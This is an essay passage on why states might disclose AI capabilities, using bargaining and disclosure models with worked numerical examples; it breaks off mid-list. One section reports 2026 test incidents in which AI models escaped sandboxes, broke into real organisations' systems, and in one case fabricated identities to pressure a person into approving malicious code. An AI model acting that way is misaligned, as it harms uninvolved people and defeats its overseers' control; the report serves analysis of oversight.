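# Why states might be transparent with one another about AI capabilities and intentions

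## What governments can and cannot know about each other's AI

Transparency between states about artificial intelligence (AI) means that one government can learn the relevant facts about another's AI, whether because the other government shares them, because inspectors are allowed to look, or because the facts are in plain view. Disclosure is narrower and means a government's deliberate release of such information to another government or to the public. States have practised both with weapons for decades. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile bases. No comparable arrangement exists for AI, though governments now regard it as a source of military and economic strength.

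It is not obvious that a government should want to be transparent about its AI. Showing rivals how strong its AI is may deter them, but it may also help them improve their own. Keeping quiet may protect an advantage, at the risk of frightening neighbours into doing something rash.

Suppose that State A and State B are rivals, and that companies in both build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. In late 2026 the United States and China fit that description. State C is a smaller state. It does not develop AI at that level and depends on others for chips or models. B worries that A's AI could be turned against it, while C wonders whether it can safely run its hospitals and power grid on what A sells. There are four different things that either of them might want to know about A:

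1. Capability: what can A's AI systems do? The question takes in systems that private companies hold, if A's government could call on them.
2. Reliability: do the systems do what their operators want, including in conditions that nobody tested?
3. Deployment: where does A use them? Drafting trade briefs is one thing and advising a missile crew is another.
4. Intention: what does A's government plan to do with its AI, now or once it is stronger?

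A government can know how capable another state's AI is without knowing how reliable it is, where it is deployed or what that state plans to do with it. State B could know precisely how well state A's best model finds security flaws in software, for example, but not know whether A's army uses it. Capability is the easiest of the four to measure, since a tester with access to a model can set it tasks and score the results. Reliability takes many more tests, because the failures that matter may be rare. Testing a model doesn't show where a government has installed it, and a government can change its plans overnight without moving any computers.

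### Why AI is harder to watch than missiles

Missiles are physical objects with a measurable length and range. They need launchers, which inspectors can count, and a rival with satellites can watch their test flights. A trained AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. The file can be copied at almost no cost without moving the original, so a rival would learn almost nothing from counting copies.

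The same AI model can serve both civilians and soldiers. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) draws on two properties that the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe use to explain why some technologies are hard to bring under arms control. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military use, and integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both sectors. When distinguishability is low, a state needs a great deal of information about another state's technology to feel reassured, but if integration is also high, the inspections that would supply this information are likely to expose the other state's military weaknesses. General-purpose AI has low distinguishability and high integration. Computers that run climate models can also run simulations for war planners, and a model that helps doctors diagnose patients could, with some adaptation, help medics sort the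 wounded on a battlefield.

Hickey, who works at OpenAI, finds ambiguity at every stage of a model's development and use, from the data, algorithms and computing power that go into it, through its capabilities and applications, to its deployment. Hickey argues by analogy from technologies such as drones and satellites, and does not document a case in which one state misread another's AI. The argument allows for exceptions, because adapting a civilian model for military use takes work, such as fitting it to weapons and testing it with troops, and the longer that work takes, the more another state can notice. AI may also help that state's analysts sift what they notice, but it makes false information easier to produce. Hickey does not say whether AI would help or hinder the analysts overall.

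Governments own their missiles, but companies build most frontier AI, and a company may use its strongest model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. Official comparisons can therefore miss the most capable models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the American government. In April 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to be about eight months behind the frontier. Its chart compares publicly released models, so a better model used only inside a company, in either country, would not have changed that estimate.

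Governments' use of AI is even harder to observe. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that states and their suppliers both have reasons to say little about AI in diplomacy, intelligence and security work. States do not want to reveal their methods, and companies do not want to publicise failures or break contracts. The most consequential uses are therefore the least visible. Pozniak and Sania also screened 79,954 research records, mostly titles and abstracts, and identified 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy. That count is consistent with their argument, but it could also simply mean that few researchers have taken an interest.

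### What a government does not know about its own systems

So far the trouble has been that A knows something and B does not. Often A does not know either.

For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures and met nobody who felt confident predicting how AI would change international security. One of them, the retired American general Jack Shanahan, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Part of the difficulty is technical. Recent models do better when they use more computing power to reason about a problem, so a task that is impossible at a low setting can become possible at a higher one. What a model can do therefore depends on how much computing power its user is willing to use, and a test with a fixed amount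 shows only the minimum the model is capable of.

Reliability is even harder to judge, as accidents in the summer of 2026 showed. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On July 30, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model reached the internet during security tests involving another firm's test environment, then entered the real systems of three organisations. Claude was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic explains that a misconfiguration had left it connected.

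Meta disclosed a similar incident a week later. Irregular, a testing firm it had hired, had made a configuration error of its own, and one of Meta's models got online and exploited a security flaw in another company's service (Ortutay 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, Associated Press).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, also had an accident. On August 4 it announced that agents (models that act on a computer by themselves instead of only answering questions) had done potentially harmful things to real people and organisations during its own security tests. One had invented online identities to press a person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, but their behaviour surprised it. It says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, Ortutay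 reports. The models came from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude Mythos 5 was one of them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the institute all point out that the testers had removed safeguards that ship with the public versions, so these cases are poor evidence about the products customers use. They are much better evidence about who knew what, and when. Anthropic found its three incidents by going back through old test records. Suppose that, just before that review, B had asked A whether any AI system built on A's soil had broken into someone else's computers. A might have asked its companies, received sincere answers and replied "no", which would have been false. Even an honest state that is eager to share information can be unable to disclose what others want to know, because its companies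 may not know it themselves.

A government can disclose test results, the conditions of the tests, and reports of accidents, and it can let investigators in. Anthropic has signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR wide access to test records and to staff, who may share confidential information with it. A rival government could hardly expect that much access, and even METR would have to guess what the models will do next from an account of what they have done.

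### What outsiders can learn without being told

State B can still learn about state A's AI if A says nothing. Its best source is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and American testers have learned a good deal from them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how such a test works. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It then ran its own tests and found the model as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software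 test that CAISI had written itself, whose answers could not have leaked into the training data. CAISI also measured hacking ability, resistance to hijacking by outsiders and safeguards against misuse, for which Z.ai had published no results.

How much a government can learn about a foreign model depends heavily on whether it has the weights. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the days between the model's launch and the planned publication of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. The estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single set of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. Even so, the tests showed a large gap between Kimi K3 and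 the strongest models. On those tasks Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts.

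The next model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. The company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It is the most recent Chinese model in NIST's list of news about CAISI's work. Japan's AI safety institute has also tested it. The institute's evaluation, published on October 30, found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan is roughly in State C's position, and it did not need to rely on either rival's word.

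Chinese readers may reasonably doubt the US government's tests of Chinese AI models. When CAISI evaluated some earlier DeepSeek models, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results made it clear "that American AI dominates", as NIST records. The centre has since changed its name, and its duties, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include both assessing adversaries' systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. However, CAISI describes its methods in detail, and anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. Some of the other tests are secret to keep the answers from leaking. UK AISI has run its own tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though Britain is not entirely neutral either.

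Good faith between governments would not remove every limit on what they can know about each other's AI. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. It also finds that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee is arguing for an American alternative, so it is not a neutral source, but its second finding amounts to an admission that the United States can test Chinese models in the laboratory without knowing everywhere they are used in its own economy.

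Closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, are harder to study from outside. Developers usually publish a "system card" describing a new model's tests and their results, but they decide what goes into it. A foreign government can also buy access like any other customer, but that version has safeguards on and may refuse the tasks a tester wants to set. CAISI and UK AISI have tested American models with those safeguards off, which is a kind of access that an ally can get but a rival would not.

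For the rest, B must rely on older methods. This assessment of them draws on other fields, not on any public record of AI intelligence work. Satellite images of data centres, including their cooling plant and power lines, give B a rough idea of how much computing a site could support. Chip sales help B estimate how many processors A has, though smuggling and domestic production make the estimate less certain. Hickey considers computing power the most promising of a model's ingredients for telling civilian from military projects. But neither satellite images nor sales records show what the processors are being used for. Espionage might, since a spy could in principle obtain internal test results or the minutes of a cabinet meeting. But B may find it hard to check what its spies report, and it can seldom show the evidence to anyone else without exposing the spy.

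### Talk, evidence and signals

A's private information is whatever A knows about itself that B still does not know after watching it. Economists call this situation asymmetric information. Formal models usually reduce the hidden fact to a single trait, called the state's type, such as strong or weak, or restrained or aggressive. B starts with a belief about A's type, perhaps a 30% chance that A is aggressive, and revises it based on what A says and does.

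Some of what A says is cheap talk, which means that A gives up nothing by saying it and nobody can check it. For example, A might say, "Our military AI is purely defensive." An aggressive A would say the same, so B has little reason to change its mind.

Verifiable evidence is evidence that the receiver can check, so that the sender may withhold it but cannot fake it. Published weights come close. Z.ai could describe GLM-5.2's coding as it pleased, but once the weights were out CAISI could run the model and see. Even so, weights prove only that this model exists, and B may be more interested in whether A has a better one in reserve. (Engineers are also working on ways to prove a claim about a model without handing the model over.)

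A costly signal is an act that informs others because a state of a different type would lose too much by copying it. Suppose A opens its military data centres to B's inspectors. If an aggressive state would have too much to hide to risk this, B gains evidence that A is not aggressive. Even a large sacrifice would not help B distinguish aggressive states from peaceful ones if both could bear it equally well.

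All of these definitions assume that A knows its own type. That is a tolerable simplification for capability and intention, but it looks doubtful for reliability after the summer of 2026, when companies with access to every record learned only afterwards what their models had done. A may have no secret to keep about reliability. It has more test records than B, but even if it shared them all, neither would know what the systems will do next.

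## How hidden AI capabilities can lead to war, and when disclosure prevents it

War destroys things that both sides want. If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, they would do better to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) tries to explain why even rational leaders sometimes fail to do this. The article is theoretical, with historical examples, and does not discuss AI, but its argument applies to hidden capabilities of any kind.

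The argument starts from the premise that war costs both sides something. Suppose A and B are quarrelling over a prize, such as territory. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. On average A gets p − c_A from fighting, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than that. B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + c_B. Since both costs are above zero, p + c_B is larger than p − c_A, and both sides prefer any division in between to war. Fearon calls this gap the bargaining range.

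The result assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, which they usually can if they are willing to add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that even an indivisible prize need not lead to war. They could draw lots for it, with each side's odds the same as in a war, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

Each government has private information about its forces, its plans and how much it would suffer to get its way, so two rational governments can both expect to win a war. Fearon argues that ignorance alone doesn't explain why they fight, because the ignorant side could simply ask. But the other side gains by lying. It may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate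 threats against Serbia. The warning was true, but Germany's state secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and it made little impression in Berlin.

So bargaining can fail even when there is a deal that both sides prefer to war. Fearon also shows, in a simple model, that cheap talk does not change the risk of war, because the rival makes the same demand whatever it hears.

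### A worked example

Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and that war would cost A and B 10 each. A has been developing military AI in secret. If the AI is strong, A would win a war with probability 0.7, and if it is weak, with probability 0.5. A knows which it is and B does not. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war. (The numbers are invented, but Powell uses a similar set-up.)

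If A is strong, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from war, and if it is weak, 50 − 10 = 40. Assuming A accepts an offer equal to what it expects from fighting, B has only two offers worth considering, 60 and 40.

| B offers A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average if it thinks A strong with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A accepts and B keeps 60 | A fights and B expects 20 | 46.7 |
| 60 | A accepts and B keeps 40 | A accepts and B keeps 40 | 40 |

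B offers 40 because its expected payoff from doing so is 46.7, compared with 40 from the safe offer. One time in three, A turns out to be strong and they fight. Neither state has made a mistake when this happens, since B knew the risk and accepted it to avoid conceding more.

If A is strong, it could prevent war by proving its strength, but not by merely asserting it. Given proof, B would offer 60 and end up with 40 instead of 20.

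Armies have sometimes proved their strength to an opponent. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, recounts how a large Confederate army surrounded a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862. John Wilder, the Union commander, had already refused several demands to surrender and suspected another bluff, so a Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns. Wilder then surrendered. No state has a comparable way to inspect another state's AI capabilities, although open weights let a rival inspect some of them.

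### Who gains from the proof

In the example, a strong A gets 60 whether it fights or settles. Settling saves the 20 that war would destroy, but B keeps all of it because B makes the only offer, so A has little reason to prove its strength. If the two sides split the saving equally, A would get 70, and if A made the only offer, it could demand 80. A government's reason to disclose its strength therefore depends on its bargaining power. B might promise a reward for proof, but once it had seen the proof, it would have no reason to offer more than 60.

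If B thinks the probability that A is strong is above 1/2, B does better to offer 60 than to gamble on 40, and there is no war in this case either. A weak A then receives 20 more than it would if B knew the truth, so it gains from staying opaque. If B's inspectors got into A's data centres and found weak AI, they would move 20 from A to B without saving any lives. B therefore has a good reason to want inspections, and A has a good reason to refuse them, even when neither government wants to fight.

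### Secrets that are worth more in a war

The example assumes that A's chance of winning stays the same after it reveals its capabilities. That may be false for AI. Suppose A's AI is strong because it has found flaws in the software that runs B's air defences. If A has to reveal the flaws to prove its strength, B will fix them. If that cuts A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.6, A can expect only 50 from war, so B will offer only 50. A would have done better to keep the flaws secret and go to war, from which it could expect 60.

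Lindsey models this trade-off formally and finds that both strong and weak states may hide their capabilities even when proof is free and fully believable. In the model, war can also start because a state overestimates its rival. The state may prepare for attacks the rival cannot make and leave itself open to those the rival can make. The rival may then prefer fighting a badly prepared opponent to accepting the concessions on offer.

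Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 fits this pattern. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about Russia's forces than Russia did about Japan's. The Russians might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria had they known how strong Japan was, but they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and Japan would have made its own victory less likely by explaining how it planned to win.

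It is hard to say how often this happens. If hidden capabilities were a common cause of war, we would expect leaders facing a stubborn rival to sometimes conclude that it was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their view of a rival's willingness to fight. For AI, this suggests that B may care less about A's test scores than about what A would be prepared to do.

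So far, chance has determined whether A's AI is strong or weak, but governments can choose what to build. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no secrets and can invest in arms before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has built, even though this creates a risk of war.

The worked example shows how this can happen if we change it so that building strong AI costs A 15. If B were sure that A had built it, B would offer 60, and A could take the 60 without building. If B were sure that A had not built it, B would offer 40, and A would do better to build in secret and fight, which yields 60 − 15 = 45. Neither belief can last, so the only equilibrium is for A to build half the time and B to offer 40 three-quarters of the time, which leads to war in 37.5% of cases.

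Perfect transparency would remove this uncertainty. Lindsey notes that Meirowitz and Sartori also found peace when states in their model could reveal their arms perfectly. In the example, B would offer 60 if it saw that A had built strong AI and 40 if it saw that A had not. A would then never fight, but it would always build, because building would leave it with 45 rather than 40.

In a model by Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), direct peace talks lead to more war overall. Talks make war less likely for any given level of arms, but they also make arming less risky, so states arm more, and the extra arming causes more war than the talks prevent. A suitable mediator avoids this problem. The model is not about AI, but anyone who designs a disclosure scheme for AI should ask what states would build in response to it.

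### When full knowledge leads to war

A commitment problem is a state's inability to bind itself to keep a promise once doing so is no longer in its interest. Powell argues that such problems can cause war even between states that know everything about each other, if power is about to shift far enough and fast enough. The result may be a preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

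Suppose the prize now pays out 10 a year for ten years. A war still costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the remaining payouts. The two sides are evenly matched today, but both know that next year A will have AI that raises its chance of winning to 0.9.

If B attacks now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40. If it waits a year, A could get 0.9 × 90 − 10 = 71 by fighting for the remaining 90. B would have to leave A at least that much, so B would get at most 19. Even if A lets B have all of the first year's 10, B ends up with only 29, so it attacks. Both would rather have shared the prize equally for ten years and received 50 each, but nobody could hold A to that once it was stronger. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.7, B could get 47 by waiting and would not attack.

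Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept, so B could have a motive for war even without fearing that A will attack one day.

Although disclosure can prevent a war when it proves strength that A already has, it can start one when A's lead is still to come, because B then has a reason to attack while it still can. If B did not know about the AI that A will have next year, it would see an evenly matched rival and settle. A would therefore need a credible way to promise restraint when it discloses its coming lead.

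In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) are more hopeful about transparency because the rising state in their model chooses whether to invest in arms. If its rival can see that investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the rising state and peace prevails. If the rival cannot see it, the rising state may try to finish a weapon before it is discovered, and the rival may strike on suspicion alone. Transparency therefore helps most early, while the rising state can still decide not to arm. It may work less well for AI than for bombs, because companies build frontier models for their customers and would probably continue whatever the rival threatened.

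Powell's historical example is Britain before the Second World War. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. As they learned more, they became more willing to fight, which is hard to explain with a model in which war comes only from ignorance.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and gives more weight to commitment problems. The argument extends Fearon's theory and is not based on anything states have done. How strong it is depends on how fast AI will shift military power, which is still uncertain.

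### Boasting about military AI

States also have reasons to exaggerate their capabilities, as they did in the missile and space races of the Cold War. In January 2026, the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) issued its AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The department's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including AI-powered swarms and agents that help manage battles. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the memorandum calls the shift to military AI a "race" and tells the military to build on its lead over America's adversaries.

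A critic in The Conversation called this "AI peacocking". In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung describe the Pentagon's AI as a public relations instrument as well as a military tool, and think its aim is to extract more money from taxpayers. If they are right, the display is meant for Americans, and a rival should not read too much into it. But foreigners can see it too. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, describes American leadership in AI as partly "an external signaling mechanism".

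In the worked example, a boast without evidence changes nothing, because A could make it whether or not it was strong. The harm comes later, when A really is strong and B doesn't believe it. Boasts about the future could be worse. On Powell's logic, a rival that half believes the United States will become dominant has some reason to act before that happens, even if the claim is inflated. This is an inference from the model, and Chinese officials may well have dismissed the memorandum as routine Pentagon rhetoric.

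A state can make loud claims about its AI capabilities while keeping the details secret. The Nation (2026) reports that the Pentagon, citing national security, said very little about its multimillion-dollar contracts with AI companies until a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude made some details public. A rival could hear that American military AI was formidable but had little way to check.

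Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the American operation against Iran showed that AI is central to how the US fights. US Central Command used Claude in the operation, through a system made by Palantir. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that air power failed in the same war even with AI's help. Both could be right, since an army can rely heavily on AI and still not achieve its aims. But if analysts can watch the same war and disagree about what AI contributed, one state could give another all its test results and the two might still disagree about who would win. Fearon would attribute that to the limits of human reasoning, which disclosure does not remove.

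### Would better prediction help?

AI might reduce the uncertainty by estimating a rival's strength better than human analysts can. There is little direct evidence on this, but the worked example suggests the effect depends on what B believed beforehand.

An imperfect intelligence system can lower or raise the risk of war, depending on what B believed beforehand. Suppose B has a system that studies satellite images and chip purchases, labels A "strong" or "weak", and is right 80% of the time. If B initially thinks A is strong with probability 1/3, the system reduces the risk of war from 33% to about 7%, because B now usually makes the higher offer when A is strong. If B initially thinks the probability is 60%, it would have offered 60 without the system, with no risk of war. Now the system sometimes mistakes a strong A for a weak one, B offers only 40, and the risk rises to 12%. With a perfect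 system, the risk would be zero in both cases.

Prediction could also help A learn about itself. In *War as an Internal Information Problem*, an early draft, Davis (2021) asks what happens when a state has imperfect information about its own characteristics. The accidents of summer 2026 suggest that this is a fair question. Suppose that neither side in the worked example knows whether A's AI is strong, and that both put the probability at 1/3. A then expects 46.7 from war, B offers that amount, and they settle. If A now tests its AI to learn how strong it is, the one-in-three risk of war returns unless B also learns the results.

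Governments would also react if rivals could judge their strength more easily. If A learned that B was judging A's strength from its cooling plants and power lines, A could disguise them or build decoys, and in Meirowitz and Sartori's model it has a motive to do so. Governments would keep their forecasts secret too. B could tell A that its system predicted a crushing defeat for A, but B would say that whatever the system had predicted. To convince A, B would have to show how the system reached its answer, which would reveal what B knew about A's forces and how it had found out.

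## Why a state might disclose, and what others infer from silence

In the bargaining example above, a weak A could gain by hiding its weakness from B, but only if B does not treat A's silence as a sign of weakness. Under certain conditions, B should infer weakness from A's silence.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a seller of apples to explain why buyers assume the worst when a seller is silent. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three".

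The same reasoning can apply to states. Suppose that inspectors can score the reliability of any state's AI safeguards, and states' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each state knows its own score, can prove it without giving anything up, and wants other governments to think it is as high as possible. Other governments assume that a silent state has the average score of all the silent states.

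If every state keeps quiet, that average is 50. A state with a score of 80 would do better to prove it, and so would every other state above 50. Once they have, the silent states are those between 0 and 50, and their average is 25. States between 25 and 50 now have a reason to disclose, which lowers the average to 12.5. The process ends only when every state with a score above zero has disclosed it. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen at once, since each government can work out the steps in advance.

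Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman and a buyer. The buyer does best to adopt "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. If this worked for AI, governments would publish their test results without a treaty. Even states with poor safeguards would publish, to avoid looking worse than they are.

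This unravelling has not happened, even among AI companies, which have customers to impress. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to AI developers' safety policies, cites an index in which developers became less transparent after an initial improvement. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong for AI, and economists have studied what happens when each one fails.

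### What stops the unravelling

Disclosure usually costs something. Suppose proving a score costs a state the equivalent of 10 points in inspectors' fees and staff time. A state with a score of 20 that disclosed would be left with 10. If all the states below 20 stay silent, their average is also 10, so the state at 20 does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. States above 20 disclose, and those below it stay silent.

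Smith's lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the general rule. If disclosure has a cost c, the threshold T for disclosing is the score at which T − c equals the average score below T. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, T is twice the cost, so nobody discloses if the cost is 50 or more.

The form of the cost matters as well as its size. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure is still possible if every sender, after paying, does at least as well as it would if others thought the worst of it. A flat cost of 10 fails this test, because a state with a score of 5 would end up at −5. A cost equal to a tenth of the score passes it. A flat inspection fee therefore lets the states with the worst safeguards plausibly cite the fee as their reason for not disclosing.

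Smith also notes that senders as a group gain nothing from disclosing. In the example, other governments' opinions of all states average 50 whether or not anyone discloses. If disclosing takes 10 points from a state, four-fifths of states still disclose, so the average state is 8 points worse off than if all had agreed to keep quiet. Other governments might still want the information. C, for example, would like to know which supplier's safeguards work before it buys anything.

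A state may also stay silent because it has nothing to show. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains that managers can keep quiet about forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings, because investors may not know whether a manager has a forecast. Suppose half of all states have never tested their safeguards and cannot prove that they haven't. If those safeguards would score 50 on average, a state that tested its own and scored 30 can stay silent, and others won't be able to tell it from an untested state.

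The threshold in this case is about 41. A tested state would disclose a score of 45 but not one of 35, because the silent states, tested and untested together, average about 41. If only one state in ten lacked evidence, the threshold would drop to about 24. This obstacle seems especially relevant to AI because, after the accidents of summer 2026, a government can plausibly say that it does not know how its companies' models have behaved, even if it does know.

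Milgrom's result likewise depends on the buyer being able to verify, in effect, the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." No inspector can verify that statement when a government makes it. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the evidence, and finds that the salesman then shows the most favourable pieces. A state with 100 test results and visitors who have time for ten would presumably show the ten best. The visitors should then assume that the other 90 are no better than the worst result they saw.

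Espionage could help restore the unravelling or work against it. In a model of leaks from companies, Schaefer (2022) finds that a higher chance of leaks can have either effect. It makes bad news harder to hide, but it also makes investors think better of a company when nothing leaks, which gives managers more reason to try to hide bad news. By analogy, if B's spies are known to be good and have found nothing, B will think well of A's safeguards, so A gains more from hiding a problem successfully.

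How much a state discloses also depends on the choices the receiver faces. In the safeguards example, other governments think a little better of a state for every extra point, but many real decisions are all or nothing. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) show in *Withholding Verifiable Information* that all-or-nothing decisions let a sender withhold a good deal. Suppose C will buy A's AI system only if it expects a reliability score of at least 75. A can truthfully announce that the score is "at least 50". If every supplier above 50 announces the same thing, their average is 75 and C buys. A supplier with a score of 90 has no reason to say more, because C is already buying, and one with a score of 55 makes a sale it would have lost under full disclosure.

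Disclosure can also fail because the receiver keeps all the benefit. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer who could prove how much a product is worth to them before the seller names a price. The seller would then charge exactly that much, so the buyer has no reason to prove it. In the bargaining example, a strong A also had nothing to gain from disclosing, so a weak A could stay silent without being exposed.

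People often draw the wrong conclusion from silence, though all of these models assume they draw the right one. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Intelligence analysts are probably warier than the people in such experiments, but they rarely get that kind of feedback, because a government may never learn what a silent rival was hiding.

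### When there is no such thing as good news

The argument so far assumes that every state wants others to think its score is as high as possible. That is reasonable for safeguards but much less so for military capability, because a government may want one audience to think it strong and another to think it harmless.

Suppose that a state's military AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that its government is equally likely to care mostly about deterring a rival or mostly about reassuring its neighbours. Outsiders know neither fact. This gives four equally common kinds of state:

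| | Strong AI | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to deter | Discloses | Stays silent |
| Wants to reassure | Stays silent | Discloses |

Half of the silent states are strong and half are weak, so outsiders learn nothing about a state's capability from its silence. No silent state wants to disclose, since proof of its capability would shift outsiders' beliefs in the direction it does not want. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, finds a similar effect in a model of sellers. When a buyer does not know whether the seller wants to make the sale, silence could mean good news from a reluctant seller or bad news from a keen one, so sellers need not all end up disclosing.

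Outsiders may know a state's motives and still learn little from its silence. Smith describes a model by the economist Alfred Wagenhofer in which a company wants to impress investors without provoking a competitor. In some equilibria, the company discloses only middling news. It withholds great news because that would attract the competitor and terrible news because that would put off investors, so its silence could mean either.

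Governments have behaved this way with other weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. If inspectors find no weapons, an opportunistic big power will attack. If they find some, the big power may be deterred, but it may also attack because it concludes that the small power would share them with terrorists. Inspectors can count weapons but cannot verify intentions, so a state may not reveal its capability for fear of sending the wrong signal about how it would use it.

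The model always has one equilibrium in which the small power reveals everything and another in which it reveals nothing. Ambiguity can make both sides better off. A small power that knows inspectors will expose its weakness has a strong reason to arm, but if the big power is unsure whether it is armed, that doubt may protect it well enough without weapons. However, ambiguity also leads some big powers to attack by mistake, because they do not know that the small power is armed.

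Baliga and Sjöström's main historical example is Iraq, which had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Anyone who reasoned like Grossman's apple buyer and took Iraq's secrecy as proof that it was hiding weapons would have been wrong.

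### A warning that also reveals a lead

If a government warns others of a danger in its own AI, they can protect themselves, but its rival may wonder how advanced a country must be to have found that danger. Ding (2026) models this problem for competing AI laboratories in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

A laboratory tests its model and may find verifiable evidence that the model is dangerous. The laboratory also knows whether it is ahead of its rival, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone but could still lose its lead. A public warning proves only the danger. Outside defenders then fix the problem, for example by patching vulnerable software, and the rival either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, perhaps by starting a training run early. Proof of the danger makes speeding up riskier for the rival. But laboratories that are ahead find dangers more often, so the rival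 may also infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead, which would give the rival more to gain from catching up.

The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple:

- Of every 100 laboratories with evidence of danger, 60 are ahead (q = 0.6).
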